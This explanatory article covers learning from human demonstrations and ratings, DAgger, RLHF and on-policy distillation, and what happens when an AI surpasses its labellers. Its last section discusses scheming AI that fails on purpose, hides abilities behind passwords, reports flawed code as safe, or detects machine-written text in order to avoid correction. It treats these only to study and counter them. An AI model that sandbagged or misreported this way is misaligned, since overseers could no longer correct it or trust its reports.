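# Training AI on human corrections, and its limits when the AI surpasses its human teachers

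## Learning from people: demonstrations, ratings and what it means to exceed human ability

Many AI systems learn partly from people, who demonstrate tasks or rate what the system has done. In one family of methods, developers run the system, ask people what it should have done in the situations it reached, retrain it on their answers, and repeat. For several of these methods, researchers have proved that the resulting system will reach a minimum level of performance if people's answers meet certain conditions. Those conditions become harder to meet when the system gets better at the task than its teachers.

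Suppose an engineer asks an AI coding assistant to stop a company's online shop from charging customers twice when they double-click the payment button. The assistant opens files, searches the code, runs commands, edits a few lines, runs the tests and submits a change. Each of these steps is an action. The state is the situation in which the assistant chooses its next action. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), who train agents for this kind of work in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, define the state as the original request, every action the agent has taken and every result that came back.

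A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, written π(a | s) for action a and state s. People have policies too. For example, an engineer who took over the payment problem halfway through might disable the button after the first click with probability 0.7 and change the server's code with probability 0.3.

A labeller is anyone whose answers become training data. Labellers who supply the action they would take themselves are demonstrators, and those who rate or compare actions the system has taken are judges. The same person can do both jobs, but they require different abilities.

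### Training on demonstrations

*Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines imitation learning as the attempt to acquire a policy by imitating a proficient "expert". People usually use it for practical reasons. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes that having an expert demonstrate a behaviour is sometimes easier or safer than programming it or letting a robot discover it by trial and error.

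Its simplest form is behavioural cloning, which is supervised training on a fixed record of what a demonstrator did. The company might log its engineers for a year and split the logs into pairs of a state and the action the engineer took there. Training then adjusts the assistant's policy to give the recorded actions a high probability. The standard penalty for one pair is −log π(a | s), which is zero if the assistant was certain to do what the engineer did, about 0.7 if it gave that action an even chance, and about 4.6 if it gave it one chance in a hundred. The record doesn't include the alternatives the engineer considered or any measure of how good the choice was, so training gives a clumsy repair as much weight as an elegant one.

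### Training on rewards and ratings

Reinforcement learning needs no example to copy. The system acts and receives a number called the reward, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more probable. In software, some rewards can be computed automatically. For example, a program can run the tests and return 1 if they pass and 0 if they fail. But tests do not cover everything the company wants. Nobody has a formula for whether a change is easy to read or will make next year's work harder.

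Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fills that gap by learning the reward from ratings. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, break it into collecting feedback, fitting a reward model and optimising the policy. First the assistant produces two or more answers to a request and a judge picks the better one. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict such choices. A common assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that each answer has a score r and that the judge prefers answer A to answer B with probability

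1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

Equal scores give A an even chance of being preferred, a one-point lead gives it a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Fitting the model means finding scores that make the judges' choices likely. Finally, the developer runs reinforcement learning with the predicted score as the reward, usually with a penalty for moving far from the original policy, because the scores only approximate what people want. The assistant can therefore train on many requests that no person has rated, but the reward also reflects any consistent mistakes the judges made.

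Developers often combine the two kinds of labeller. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), OpenAI first trained its 2022 model InstructGPT to imitate roughly 10,000 examples, mostly written by people. It then trained a reward model on comparisons of answers to 33,000 prompts and ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts. In this standard version, the state is a single prompt, the action is the whole answer, and the episode ends after that answer. A software assistant that works through dozens of steps doesn't finish after one answer, so a judge may have to compare two long runs.

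### One state, two kinds of answer

Suppose the assistant has found that the double charge happens because two clicks send two requests and the server processes both. A demonstrator in this state writes a few lines that disable the button after the first click. A judge in the same state compares two changes the assistant has drafted. Change A disables the button. Change B gives every purchase an identifier and has the server reject any identifier it has already seen, which also prevents a double charge when a browser resends the request on its own. The judge answers that B is better.

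The main attraction of ratings is that the judge can prefer B without ever having thought of it. According to Lambert, a core intuition behind preference data is that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to produce a good one. A rating also provides an example of what to avoid, which a plain demonstration does not. But a rating is only relative. If both drafts are broken, the judge still picks the less broken one, so a preference for B is not evidence that B works. A demonstrator who knows the right repair can supply it even if the assistant has never produced anything close to it.

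Some methods put demonstrations and ratings on one scale. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) treats a demonstration as a kind of rating that ranks the demonstrator's action above anything the system does now or later. This is sensible while the engineers are better than the assistant, but once the assistant writes better repairs than they do, the same rule ranks its best work below theirs.

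### Labels collected once, or again and again

Behavioural cloning collects its labels once, all from states that the engineers reached. In use, the assistant's own actions can lead it to different states. For example, it may misname a variable in its third edit and then face a half-broken program unlike any that the engineers in the logs had to fix. This difference between the states seen in training and those met in use is called distribution shift, and it lets early errors cause later ones. DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), an algorithm from 2011, addresses this by letting the learner act and asking the demonstrator for the right action in the states the learner visits.

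Judges' preferences, like demonstrations, can be collected entirely before training or also during it. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls these approaches offline and online RLHF. The reason for going back to the judges is similar to the reason for going back to the demonstrators. As the assistant changes, it produces drafts unlike those the judges first compared, and the reward model has to extrapolate to score them. Lambert describes commercial practice as something in between. A typical contract delivers comparisons in weekly batches over about six weeks, preferably on outputs of the model in training, and Meta collected such data for Llama 2 in 14 stages.

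Going back to people costs money and, more importantly, assumes that they can still answer new questions usefully. A company's fixed record of good engineering keeps its original quality, but a query, which is one request to a person for a label or an action, may concern a state that the person would never have reached and does not understand.

### Four ways to exceed the people who teach

"Better than people" always means better than particular people at a particular task. The assistant may be better than the contractor who labels its database work but worse than the engineer who designed the database. The phrase also covers several kinds of advantage, which make the labels worse in different ways.

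The assistant may surpass an engineer only in speed, finishing in minutes a repair that the engineer could do in an afternoon. This hardly matters during training, since the developer can store the states and have people label them later. It matters when someone has to answer before an action takes effect. If the assistant stops to ask before deleting a table of customer records, it must wait for a demonstrator to name the right action or for a judge to approve the proposed one. Both can answer as well as before, but the company must choose between waiting for their answers and going without them.

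An AI system may also produce more than anyone can read. This has already happened at companies that build AI. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 80% of the code merged at Anthropic now comes from its model Claude, and that Anthropic's engineers ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the constraint on development there.

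*Superintelligent Software Engineering* (Gholinejad, 2026) gives a simple model of how many faulty changes get past human reviewers when an AI assistant submits more than they can read. If reviewers can read c changes a day and the assistant submits a larger number r, they read a fraction c/r of them. If a careful reader catches a faulty change with probability d, the share of faulty changes that get through is 1 − d × c/r. For example, if c is 50 and d is 0.8, 20% of faulty changes get through at 50 submissions a day and 92% at 500. Gholinejad wrote the model for changes based on out-of-date knowledge about a project and uses it to argue for his own tool, but the arithmetic holds for any fault.

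Volume harms oversight more than it harms training. The judges can still read a random sample of 50 changes carefully and rate them as soundly as before, and a reward model can learn from those ratings. But they can no longer be sure that somebody looked at the one change in ten thousand that exposes every customer's card number. Volume affects demonstrators less directly. They do not have to read the assistant's proposals, but they do have to read the state, which after some hundreds of steps is a large body of the assistant's work.

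Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human oversight long before experts become unable to understand it. They quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Barely reading code is different from being unable to understand it, but reviewers who let AI do the work for long enough may lose some of the skill that reviewing needs. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which developers who learned a new programming library with AI help ended up worse at understanding concepts, reading code and debugging.

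The assistant can also exceed its labellers in a third way, by doing something they cannot do. Suppose it rewrites a search routine to run forty times faster, and no engineer at the company could have written the new version, even with extra time. An engineer asked for a demonstration can offer only the slower routine, and training on that answer pulls the assistant back towards it. An engineer asked to judge may have no such difficulty, because anyone can time both routines and compare their results on a large set of searches. Developers have already moved away from human demonstrations more than from human judgments. Lambert reports that answers written by stronger models have largely replaced human-written ones as examples to imitate, while leading laboratories still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage, even though academic studies find model-written preferences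 about as good.

Finally, the assistant may produce work that its labellers, as judges, cannot check even with ample time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's older classification of superintelligence, summarised in the reading-group post *Superintelligence 5*, does not treat this case separately. His "quality superintelligence" performs intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot, but the definition does not specify whether people could verify the results. The forty-times-faster routine shows that they sometimes can.

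People can also fail to judge an AI's work on a task they can do themselves. Every engineer at the company can write a login page, but the assistant's version may contain a security flaw too subtle for any of them to find, in which case they would approve dangerous code. Casper and colleagues likewise class the failure to evaluate hard tasks as a fundamental limit of RLHF, whereas they class mistakes from haste or inattention as tractable because better procedures can reduce them. They cite, among other evidence, a study by Saunders and colleagues (2022), whose evaluators had unlimited time to check a model's summaries but missed over half of the critical errors.

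When judges cannot tell which answer is better, more ratings do not help, because the judges' errors may not cancel out. If they all like confident comments and tidy formatting, a thousand more comparisons will train the reward model to reproduce that preference more precisely. A systematic error that more labels of the same sort do not remove is called label bias.

Guarantees about learning from people are conditional. If the labels have a certain property, the trained policy will perform at least at a certain level. One theorem may require a demonstrator who answers in every state the learner visits, and another may require the demonstrator's own policy to be safe. When an AI exceeds people in speed or volume, this limits how many labels they can give and how soon. The other two kinds of excess change how useful the labels are, first those from demonstrators and then those from judges.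 Which guarantees still hold under each kind of excess?

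## How labelling the learner's own mistakes corrects them

### Why small errors grow over a long task

Suppose that after behavioural cloning, the coding assistant agrees with the company's engineers 999 times in 1,000 on the states in their logs. On a long job it will still eventually make a mistake, such as misnaming a variable. The logs don't show how to recover from that mistake, so the assistant is more likely to make another, which may take it even further from anything the engineers did.

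Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how much damage this can do. Let T be the number of steps in the task, let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let J be the expected total cost of a run. Let ε be the learner's error rate, meaning how often it picks a different action from the demonstrator, averaged over the states that the demonstrator visits. Then

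J(learner) ≤ J(demonstrator) + T²ε.

The bound has two factors of T because the learner has T chances to go wrong and a single error can spoil every step that remains. If the errors are spread evenly over the run, adding up the steps that remain after each one gives εT(T − 1)/2, or about half the bound.

Errors concentrated at the start can cause the full loss of about T²ε. The lecture slides *Interactive Imitation Learning* contain an example with three states, presented here with a fixed number of steps, T. The first action leads either to a state where every later step goes well or to one where every later step goes badly, and the learner cannot cross between them. The demonstrator always chooses correctly. The learner errs only on the first action, with probability Tε. Since first actions make up just 1/T of the record, the learner's average error rate is only ε. But with probability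 Tε it loses about T steps, for an expected loss of about T²ε. The bound is therefore tight, meaning that no better one can be proved from the error rate alone.

With T = 1000 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 1000, the total for a learner that fails at every step. The learner in the three-state example does fail at every step, because Tε is 1 and it always makes the wrong first choice. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a less extreme case from Kääriäinen, in which the learner predicts a sequence and uses each prediction as an input to the next. For the same T and ε, Kääriäinen's formula gives about 284 expected mistakes, compared with one if the errors didn't affect one another.

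### Collecting labels where the learner goes

Forward training, one of the remedies Ross and Bagnell proposed, trains a separate policy for each time step. The demonstrator labels some starting states, and the developer trains the first policy on those labels. The developer then runs that policy for one step, asks the demonstrator what to do in the states it leads to, and trains the second policy on the answers. The developer repeats this for each later step, so every policy trains on the kind of state it will meet. But a task of 1,000 steps needs 1,000 policies, trained one after another, and the developer can't stop halfway because the later steps would have no policy.

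DAgger, which Ross and colleagues posted in 2010 and published the next year, needs only one policy for the whole task. Write π* for the demonstrator's policy and πᵢ for the learner's policy in round i. The algorithm goes as follows:

1. Start with an empty dataset D and any initial policy π₁.
2. In round i, form the mixture μᵢ = βᵢπ* + (1 − βᵢ)πᵢ. At each step the demonstrator chooses the action with probability βᵢ, and otherwise the learner does.
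3. Run the mixture for T steps, once or several times, and record every state it reaches.
4. Ask the demonstrator what they would do in each of those states.
5. Add the new pairs of state and answer to D, keeping all the old ones.
6. Train πᵢ₊₁ on the whole of D, exactly as in behavioural cloning.
7. After N rounds, test the learner's policies and keep the best one.

If the assistant misnames a variable in the second round, an engineer sees the half-broken program and answers that the next action should be correcting the name. The assistant trains on that answer in the next round.

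The mixing parameter β determines only who acts, because the demonstrator labels every state, including those where the learner chose the action. Usually β is 1 in the first round, so the algorithm begins with ordinary demonstrations. After that, the developer can shrink it gradually, for example by halving it each round, or set it straight to 0. Gradual shrinking helps because early policies make so many mistakes that they spend much of a run in states a better policy would never visit. The guarantee requires the average of β over all rounds to go to zero, so that the data eventually consists of states the learner reaches through its own actions.

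### What the guarantee says

The proof treats the rounds as an online learning problem. In each round the learner commits to a policy, then finds out its loss, and may change the policy before the next round. The learner's regret is its total loss minus that of the best fixed policy, chosen with hindsight. An algorithm is no-regret if its average regret per round goes to zero as the number of rounds grows. The learner may still make errors, but over many rounds it does about as well on average as the best single policy available to it.

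In DAgger, a policy's loss in round i is how often it disagrees with the demonstrator in the states collected in that round. Retraining on all the labels so far picks the policy with the lowest total loss to date, a strategy known as "follow the leader". This strategy has no regret if the loss is strongly convex, which means roughly that its graph is bowl-shaped. *DAgger & Covariate Shift in IL* (Duisterhof, Truong and Agrawal, 2025), lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University, gives the intuition that each new batch of labels is a smaller share of the dataset than the one before, so the policy changes less and less, and a policy that fits the recent states will meet much the same states when it runs. A neural network's loss is not convex in its weights, so developers of modern AI models have to assume the no-regret property.

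Let ε_N be the error rate of the best single policy on the states from all N rounds. The learner's average error over the rounds is at most ε_N plus its average regret, apart from a small correction for the steps where the demonstrator acted. At least one of the N policies is as good as the average, so DAgger finds a policy whose error rate is close to ε_N in the states it visits itself, which cloning fails to provide.

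It remains to turn an error rate into a cost. Imagine a series of runs in which the learner acts for the first t steps and the demonstrator takes over for the rest. At t = 0 the demonstrator does everything, and at t = T the learner does. Now increase t by one at a time. Two neighbouring runs are the same up to the step where one has the learner acting and the other has the demonstrator, and afterwards the demonstrator finishes both. If the learner and the demonstrator choose the same action at that step, the two runs cost the same. If they choose differently, let u be the most that the difference can add to the total cost. The learner disagrees with probability ε on average, so the T swaps together add at most uTε. Including what is left of the regret, the result is

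J(learner) ≤ J(demonstrator) + uTε_N + O(1),

where O(1) stands for an amount that doesn't grow with T. The number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to uT.

The quantity u measures recoverability as the greatest extra loss one wrong action can cause when the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. Duisterhof and colleagues compare a walk across a flat field, where a wrong step hardly matters, with a walk along a narrow ridge. For the coding assistant, a misnamed variable might take five steps to repair, while deleting the table of customer records might ruin everything that follows. But u also depends on the demonstrator. If the engineers know how to restore the table from a backup, the deletion also takes only a few steps to repair. Since u covers the worst action in any state the learner might visit, a single irreversible action can make it large for the whole task.

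For T = 1000 and an error rate of 0.001, the bound for cloning was 1000. If u = 5, DAgger's bound is 5 × 1000 × 0.001 = 5, plus the constant. If u is near 1000, DAgger's bound is also about 1000, so the demonstrator's extra work doesn't improve the guarantee.

This comparison assumes the same error rate, ε, for both methods, which somewhat favours DAgger. Cloning's ε is measured on the demonstrator's states and DAgger's on the learner's, and it may be harder for a policy to imitate an engineer across hundreds of differently broken programs than across a year of tidy ones. When each round contains only a few runs, the general version of the theorem also calls for on the order of u²T² rounds, which is 25 million here, ignoring constants. Ross and colleagues needed far fewer in practice.

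### Karts, Mario and handwriting

Ross and colleagues' first test was Super Tux Kart, a 3D racing game. A human player supplied the correct joystick position, a number from −1 to 1, for images from the game. The learner was a linear formula that used the colours in a 25 × 19-pixel version of the screen to adjust the steering five times a second. The track floats in space, so the kart can fall off anywhere, and the researchers counted falls per lap. Each round was one lap, or about 1,000 labels.

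Cloning didn't improve with more laps by the human player, because the laps were all very similar and none showed what to do when the kart was heading for the edge. DAgger's kart almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15, by which time the player had given about 15,000 labels. With SMILe, an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell that also collects labels on the learner's states, the kart still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds. SMILe's final policy chooses at random among the policies from different rounds, so it sometimes uses the poor early ones.

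In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the future exactly. The learner saw only features of the screen and chose which of four buttons to press. The planner always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so no demonstration started right next to one, and the cloned Mario often got stuck there. DAgger collected labels from those positions, and its policy learned to get free.

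Mario also got slightly farther when the planner kept helping after the first round. On stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long, he covered an average of 2,980 units when the planner acted only in the first round and 3,030 when β halved every round. Ross and colleagues suggest that without the planner's help, the early runs produced many copies of the same stuck position, while occasional help moved Mario on to new ones. But too much help slowed learning. When they reduced β by only 10% a round, the policy was still improving after 20 rounds.

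The third test of DAgger was reading handwritten words one letter at a time, with the learner using its previous guess as one clue to the next letter. Cloning identified 83.6% of letters correctly and DAgger 85.5%. The words averaged about eight letters, and an early error affects only a small part of the later input, so errors compounded less and DAgger had less to prevent.

### When asking again makes a difference

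These results made it seem obvious that a learner on a long task needs fresh labels. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that cloning is often better than its reputation. The older bound takes the error rate as given, whereas they asked how many demonstrated runs a learner needs to reach a given quality. They assumed that the learner can represent the demonstrator's policy exactly, an assumption called realizability, and that it trains on the log loss, the −log π(a | s) penalty that developers already use for language models. For a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same state, the extra cost after n demonstrated runs is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

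8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n,

where R is the most that a whole run can gain or lose and |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from. The standard analysis of cloning, which simply counts errors, gives a bound larger by a factor of about T. If every step can cost up to 1, then R equals T. So the number of demonstrations needed grows in proportion to T, where the standard analysis has it growing with T², provided one policy serves all the steps.

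The argument is about entire runs. The learner and the demonstrator pass through the same states until they first disagree, so the chance that they disagree somewhere in a run is the same whichever of them is acting. The extra cost is at most R times that chance, and training on the log loss makes that chance fall in proportion to 1/n, however long the runs are. This is consistent with the three-state example, where the learner errs on the first action with probability Tε. Every demonstration includes the first action, so a learner able to represent the right choice soon learns it.

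Foster and colleagues also constructed a task with two states and two actions in which u is 1 and no method can get its extra cost below a constant times T/n, even with queries, so queries bring no general improvement under their assumptions. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, the cloned policy's shortfall, measured relative to the best possible total, did not grow as the runs got longer.

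Their result still allows DAgger to do better when each time step has its own policy, as in forward training. A demonstrator who varies their actions, like the engineer who disables the button seven times in ten, is harder to copy, and the main term in the error bound then falls as 1/√n. Queries bring no general advantage in that case either. Foster and colleagues think that interaction probably does help in practice and that existing theory is too coarse to show it. Their result also assumes realizability, which is a strong assumption. The kart's linear formula could hardly have represented a human driver exactly, which may be why more demonstrations didn't help it.

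Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, studied learners that cannot represent the demonstrator's policy. "On-policy" means that the training states come from the learner's own current policy. They suggest that a learner may not need to copy the demonstrator's choices if it can represent the demonstrator's value function, which gives the expected total reward for taking an action in a state and then letting the demonstrator carry on. The recoverability u is the largest gap in this function between the demonstrator's action and any other. If ten variable names would work equally well, a policy that imitates an engineer has to predict which one the engineer would pick, while the value function gives all ten the same score.

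The OVI algorithm goes through the task one step at a time, as forward training does, and requires no reward signal. At each step, it runs the policies learned so far, and the demonstrator gives an action for the states they reach. OVI then alternates between two calculations. The first finds the value function, among all those the learner can represent, that most favours the demonstrator's actions over the learner's. The second shifts the learner towards actions that score well under that function. If the true value function is among the candidates, and even the one least favourable to the learner shows almost no gap between the two, the learner must be nearly as good as the demonstrator.

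Viano and colleagues proved that the number of queries OVI needs depends on how many value functions the learner must consider, regardless of how complicated the demonstrator's policy is. They also proved that no method working from a fixed record can match this. Even in a two-step task with only two candidate value functions, such a method may need a number of demonstrations proportional to the number of states.

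They then tested the idea on four standard control tasks. The demonstrator was a network with two layers of 64 neurons, and the learners had between 2 and 64 neurons per layer. Cloning and DAgger did well at the full width but got worse as the learner shrank. OVI did best across all widths and still performed well with 2 neurons per layer. So DAgger's queries were not enough on their own, because DAgger still tries to reproduce the demonstrator's actions. In a further artificial task, OVI matched the demonstrator's reward sooner than DAgger, even though its behaviour never became more like the demonstrator's.

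### The same idea in language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. The model can therefore drift from its training examples much as the kart does. Developers increasingly respond with on-policy distillation, in which a smaller student model writes its own answer and a teacher model grades every token. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) names DAgger as an inspiration. In a 2026 research note, Fu, Huang and colleagues list Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 among the models whose developers report using the method or a close variant.

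In the version that Thinking Machines Lab describes, the penalty for a token is the logarithm of the student's probability for it minus the logarithm of the teacher's. If the student gave a token probability 0.5 and the teacher gave it 0.01, the penalty is log 50, or about 3.9. The average penalty over the student's own writing is called the reverse KL divergence, and it is zero when the two models behave identically. The teacher is a demonstrator in the sense that its grade depends only on what it would have written itself. A human demonstrator can't give grades like these, because nobody can state their probability of writing each of several thousand tokens.

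The method takes relatively little compute. The Qwen team reported that reinforcement learning brought a model to 67.6% on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, in 17,920 hours of processor time, while on-policy distillation brought the same model to 74.4% in about 1,800 hours. Thinking Machines Lab used on-policy distillation to raise a different student from 60% to 70% in about 150 training steps. It estimated that this took between a ninth and a thirtieth of the compute needed to reach the same score by imitating more of the teacher's own answers.

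In one of its examples, the student is asked how many ice cubes will be left in a hot frying pan. The right answer is none, but the student treated the question as plain arithmetic. The teacher penalised the words that began this wrong line of reasoning but not the wrong final answer, because the answer was what the teacher would have expected after that reasoning. Each token's grade reflects how likely the teacher would be to choose it given the text so far, even if that text already leads to a wrong answer.

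In tasks with many steps, a student acting alone may rarely reach a useful state early in training. Li and colleagues therefore brought back DAgger's mixing parameter for software engineering agents. At each turn, either the teacher or the student acts, and the teacher always supplies its own action as the label. The teacher acts less often as training goes on. They trained students with 4 and 8 billion parameters on 2,338 programming tasks, using a 30-billion-parameter teacher. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of real software problems, the smaller student solved 27.3% and the larger 29.8%. These scores were 3.9 and 3.6 points higher than with on-policy distillation, the best of the other methods they tried. Their method needs only the teacher's written actions, not its probabilities, so in principle a person could be the teacher.

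In most of this work the teacher is a stronger model, which is the reverse of people correcting an AI that surpasses them. One exception is self-distillation, where the teacher is a copy of the student with extra information. *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy* (2026) describes a frozen copy that receives guidance about the task that the student won't have when it is in use. The teacher's advantage then comes from its extra information rather than from greater ability.

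Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, point out that DAgger's advantage depends on an expert who can recover from the learner's errors, and that even a stronger teacher can mislead the learner when it has to continue from a faulty beginning. *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) similarly objects to using DAgger unchanged for language-model agents, because DAgger treats every label as correct. Its method filters out the teacher's errors and lets the student continue the task after a correction.

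Measurements support this worry. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the teacher that performed best itself was the least effective at teaching. Teachers tended to be effective when they gave higher probabilities to the student's correct attempts than to its incorrect ones. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?*, found that teachers' grades were noisy, especially those from larger teachers, and that removing the noisy grades made little difference to the student. They concluded that much of the benefit comes from making improbable tokens less probable, which requires no teacher. Their teacher-free method beat on-policy distillation by 16.77 points on AIME 2024. Some of the gains credited to correction in language models may therefore have another cause.

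The experiments closest to humans correcting a more capable AI use a teacher weaker than its student. *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports on a specialised teacher with half a billion parameters and students with up to 14 billion. When the gap was widest, students that imitated the teacher's answers scored 28.4 points lower than students whose own answers the teacher graded. When teacher and student came from the same base model, the difference was less than one point. Even a short period of imitation before the grading began lowered scores by 6.6 points for a student with 3 billion parameters and by 19.4 for the largest. A weak teacher was thus far more useful for grading a strong student's answers than for providing answers to imitate.

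## Using human corrections to remove unwanted behaviour, and why mistakes must be small

The learners that DAgger corrected made unintentional errors. The kart fell off the track because it couldn't yet steer any better in the states it had reached. An intentional failure, in contrast, is a bad output from a system that could have produced a good one. If the coding assistant can spot a security flaw in a change but reports that the change is safe, a judge who can't find the flaw will accept the report.

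The main worry about scheming, in which an AI pursues its own aims while appearing to cooperate, is that the AI will fail intentionally. In *An issue with training schemers with supervised fine-tuning*, Roger and Greenblatt (2024) asked whether people could still get useful work out of a scheming AI by training it to imitate humans. They assume the AI is scheming, so they don't need to know whether a particular system is.

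### A billion one-word answers

Suppose the company has a billion tasks that each need a one-word answer, such as whether a code change contains a bug. It picks 10 million of them (1%) at random and has engineers answer those. It trains the assistant to give the engineers' answers, using the usual −log π(a | s) penalty, and then lets the assistant answer the other 990 million alone.

If the assistant could give the engineer's answer a probability of 0.9 but intentionally fails by giving it 0.001, the penalty is 6.9 instead of 0.1, so training strongly discourages whatever produced the failure. The assistant can't limit its failures to the unlabelled tasks, because it can't tell which ones they are. Roger and Greenblatt expect training to remove the behaviour after a few failures at most. Both groups of tasks come from the same pool, so if there are three failures among the labelled tasks,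 there should be about 99 times as many, or 297, among the rest, for a total of 300 in a billion. Roger and Greenblatt put the rate at no more than around one in 10 million, which corresponds to a single failure among the labelled tasks.

The estimate leaves out honest mistakes, and the assistant will also copy the engineers' mistakes. The claim is only that the assistant will very rarely do worse than its best attempt at imitating an engineer.

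Roger and Greenblatt combine pessimistic assumptions about the AI with optimistic ones about training. They assume that the AI is at least roughly as capable as people, is scheming, and knows how its developers train and use it. But they also assume that it can't tell the labelled tasks from the others. If the tasks change slowly, the engineers can keep the training data current by continuing to label one in every 200. Roger and Greenblatt also assume that training works normally, setting aside gradient hacking, in which an AI manipulates how training changes it, and AI designs that need a great many examples to learn anything. Because a few failures will remain, they assume that the AI can't cause a catastrophe in very few actions.

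### How quickly training removes a failure

The claim about a few corrections rests on experiments in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained language models to hide an ability. Each model answered as well as it could if the prompt contained a password, and otherwise imitated a much weaker model. The researchers then trained the models on good answers to prompts without the password. On tasks that required long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, a single good answer was often enough to restore most of the hidden performance, and 512 worked little better than four. The models already had the ability, so training only had to change when they used it.

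Multiple-choice questions, the task most like the company's one-word answers, needed a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a one-letter answer contains less information and is easier to memorise. If the company's assistant failed 300 times on the labelled tasks instead of three, the same arithmetic would give 30,000 failures in a billion, or about one in 33,000. The experiments measured the percentage of correct answers, which is far too coarse to detect a failure rate near one in 10 million.

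Other results are also less encouraging. Small models that had hidden an ability from the start of their training needed two to four times as many examples as models that learned to hide it later. Examples from subjects other than those used to install the password were not very effective, which is a good reason to draw the labelled tasks at random from the real ones. Greenblatt and colleagues also note that their models followed a simple rule for hiding the ability. If a model hides an ability for its own reasons, whether it shows that ability might depend on the context in much more complicated ways.

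### Why long answers break the argument

Most answers the company wants from its assistant are longer than one word. Suppose the engineers write full answers to 1% of the tasks, and the assistant learns to predict each word from the words before it. An engineer wrote all of those earlier words during training, but the assistant writes them itself when it is in use.

When the assistant starts an answer, it can't tell whether the task is one of the labelled ones. But it imitates people imperfectly, and recognising a mistake is often easier than avoiding it, so partway through it may have strong evidence that no person wrote the beginning. A person wrote the beginning of every labelled answer, so the assistant can infer that no correction will follow. It can then fail without training penalising it. In Roger and Greenblatt's worst case, it does so on almost all of the unlabelled tasks.

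This is distribution shift with a worse consequence. Misnaming a variable puts an honest assistant in a state where it doesn't know what to do, but it puts a scheming assistant in a state where training has never restrained it.

The company could ask people to read a sample of the unlabelled answers, and they would notice if many were blatantly bad. But those people would be acting as judges, so they could still miss subtle failures.

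Roger and Greenblatt's first fix is to go back to training one word at a time, with a separate model for each word, as in forward training. For answers of up to ten words, the developer trains ten models, each on a different million tasks, 0.1% of the total. The engineers continue from the words the earlier models chose, so the tenth model trains on beginnings that contain the mistakes of the other nine. Each model then handles about 1,000 times as many tasks as it trained on. The estimated failure rate is therefore about one in a million for each model and one in 100,000 for all ten together.

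That rate rises with the square of the answer's length. If n models share 10 million labels, each gets 10 million/n of them and has a failure rate of about n/10 million, so the rate for a whole answer is about n²/10 million. At 1,000 words, about one answer in ten fails.

### Labelling continuations of the assistant's own text

The second repair uses one model and longer pieces of text:

1. Engineers write full answers to 0.5% of the tasks, and the assistant trains on them.
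2. The assistant writes a full answer to a new task, and the developer cuts it into pieces of about 200 words.
3. An engineer writes the first 200 words of an answer from scratch, then the 200 words that should follow the assistant's first piece, then those that should follow its first two pieces, and so on.
4. The assistant trains on these continuations. The developer goes back to step 2 with the retrained assistant, until the engineers have worked through 1% of the tasks.

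For a 1,000-word answer, the engineer writes five pieces, four of which continue the assistant's text. Roger and Greenblatt think this would cost less than ten times as much as having a human write one complete answer.

The assistant can no longer infer from a machine-written beginning whether a correction will follow, because many training examples start that way. Training and use now differ only within the current piece, where an engineer writes the latest words in training and the assistant writes them in use. Each piece must therefore be too short for the assistant to tell confidently who wrote it. To choose the length, the developer can train the AI to distinguish human from machine text, a task with known answers, and find a length at which it is never very sure. Roger and Greenblatt suggest about 200 words for larger versions of the language models of 2024. They conjecture that intentional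 failures would again number at most around one in 10 million, provided the rounds continue until the assistant can't distinguish its own writing from its previous version's.

Some evidence suggests that continuations improve an agent's ability. Li and colleagues tested a variant of their method in which the student began each programming task and the teacher took over partway through. This variant did better than imitating the teacher's complete runs and about as well as on-policy distillation. But the teacher was a stronger model, and the students weren't hiding anything, so the result doesn't test the conjecture about intentional failures.

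A commenter on the post, tjbai, asked how the method differed from DAgger. Greenblatt first replied that DAgger is in effect a way of maximising performance and only corrects errors that people can recognise, whereas he and Roger wanted a stronger guarantee. The commenter answered that DAgger has formal bounds on how errors accumulate, and that an AI can recognise its own text only because of distribution shift, which is the problem DAgger addresses. Greenblatt then conceded that he had confused DAgger with another approach and called the proposal "basically just a slight tweak of DAgger". He also agreed that the problem was a special case of well-known issues with behavioural cloning, and that the post should have made this clearer. The commenter also identified the word-by-word repair as forward training, and Greenblatt added both names to the post.

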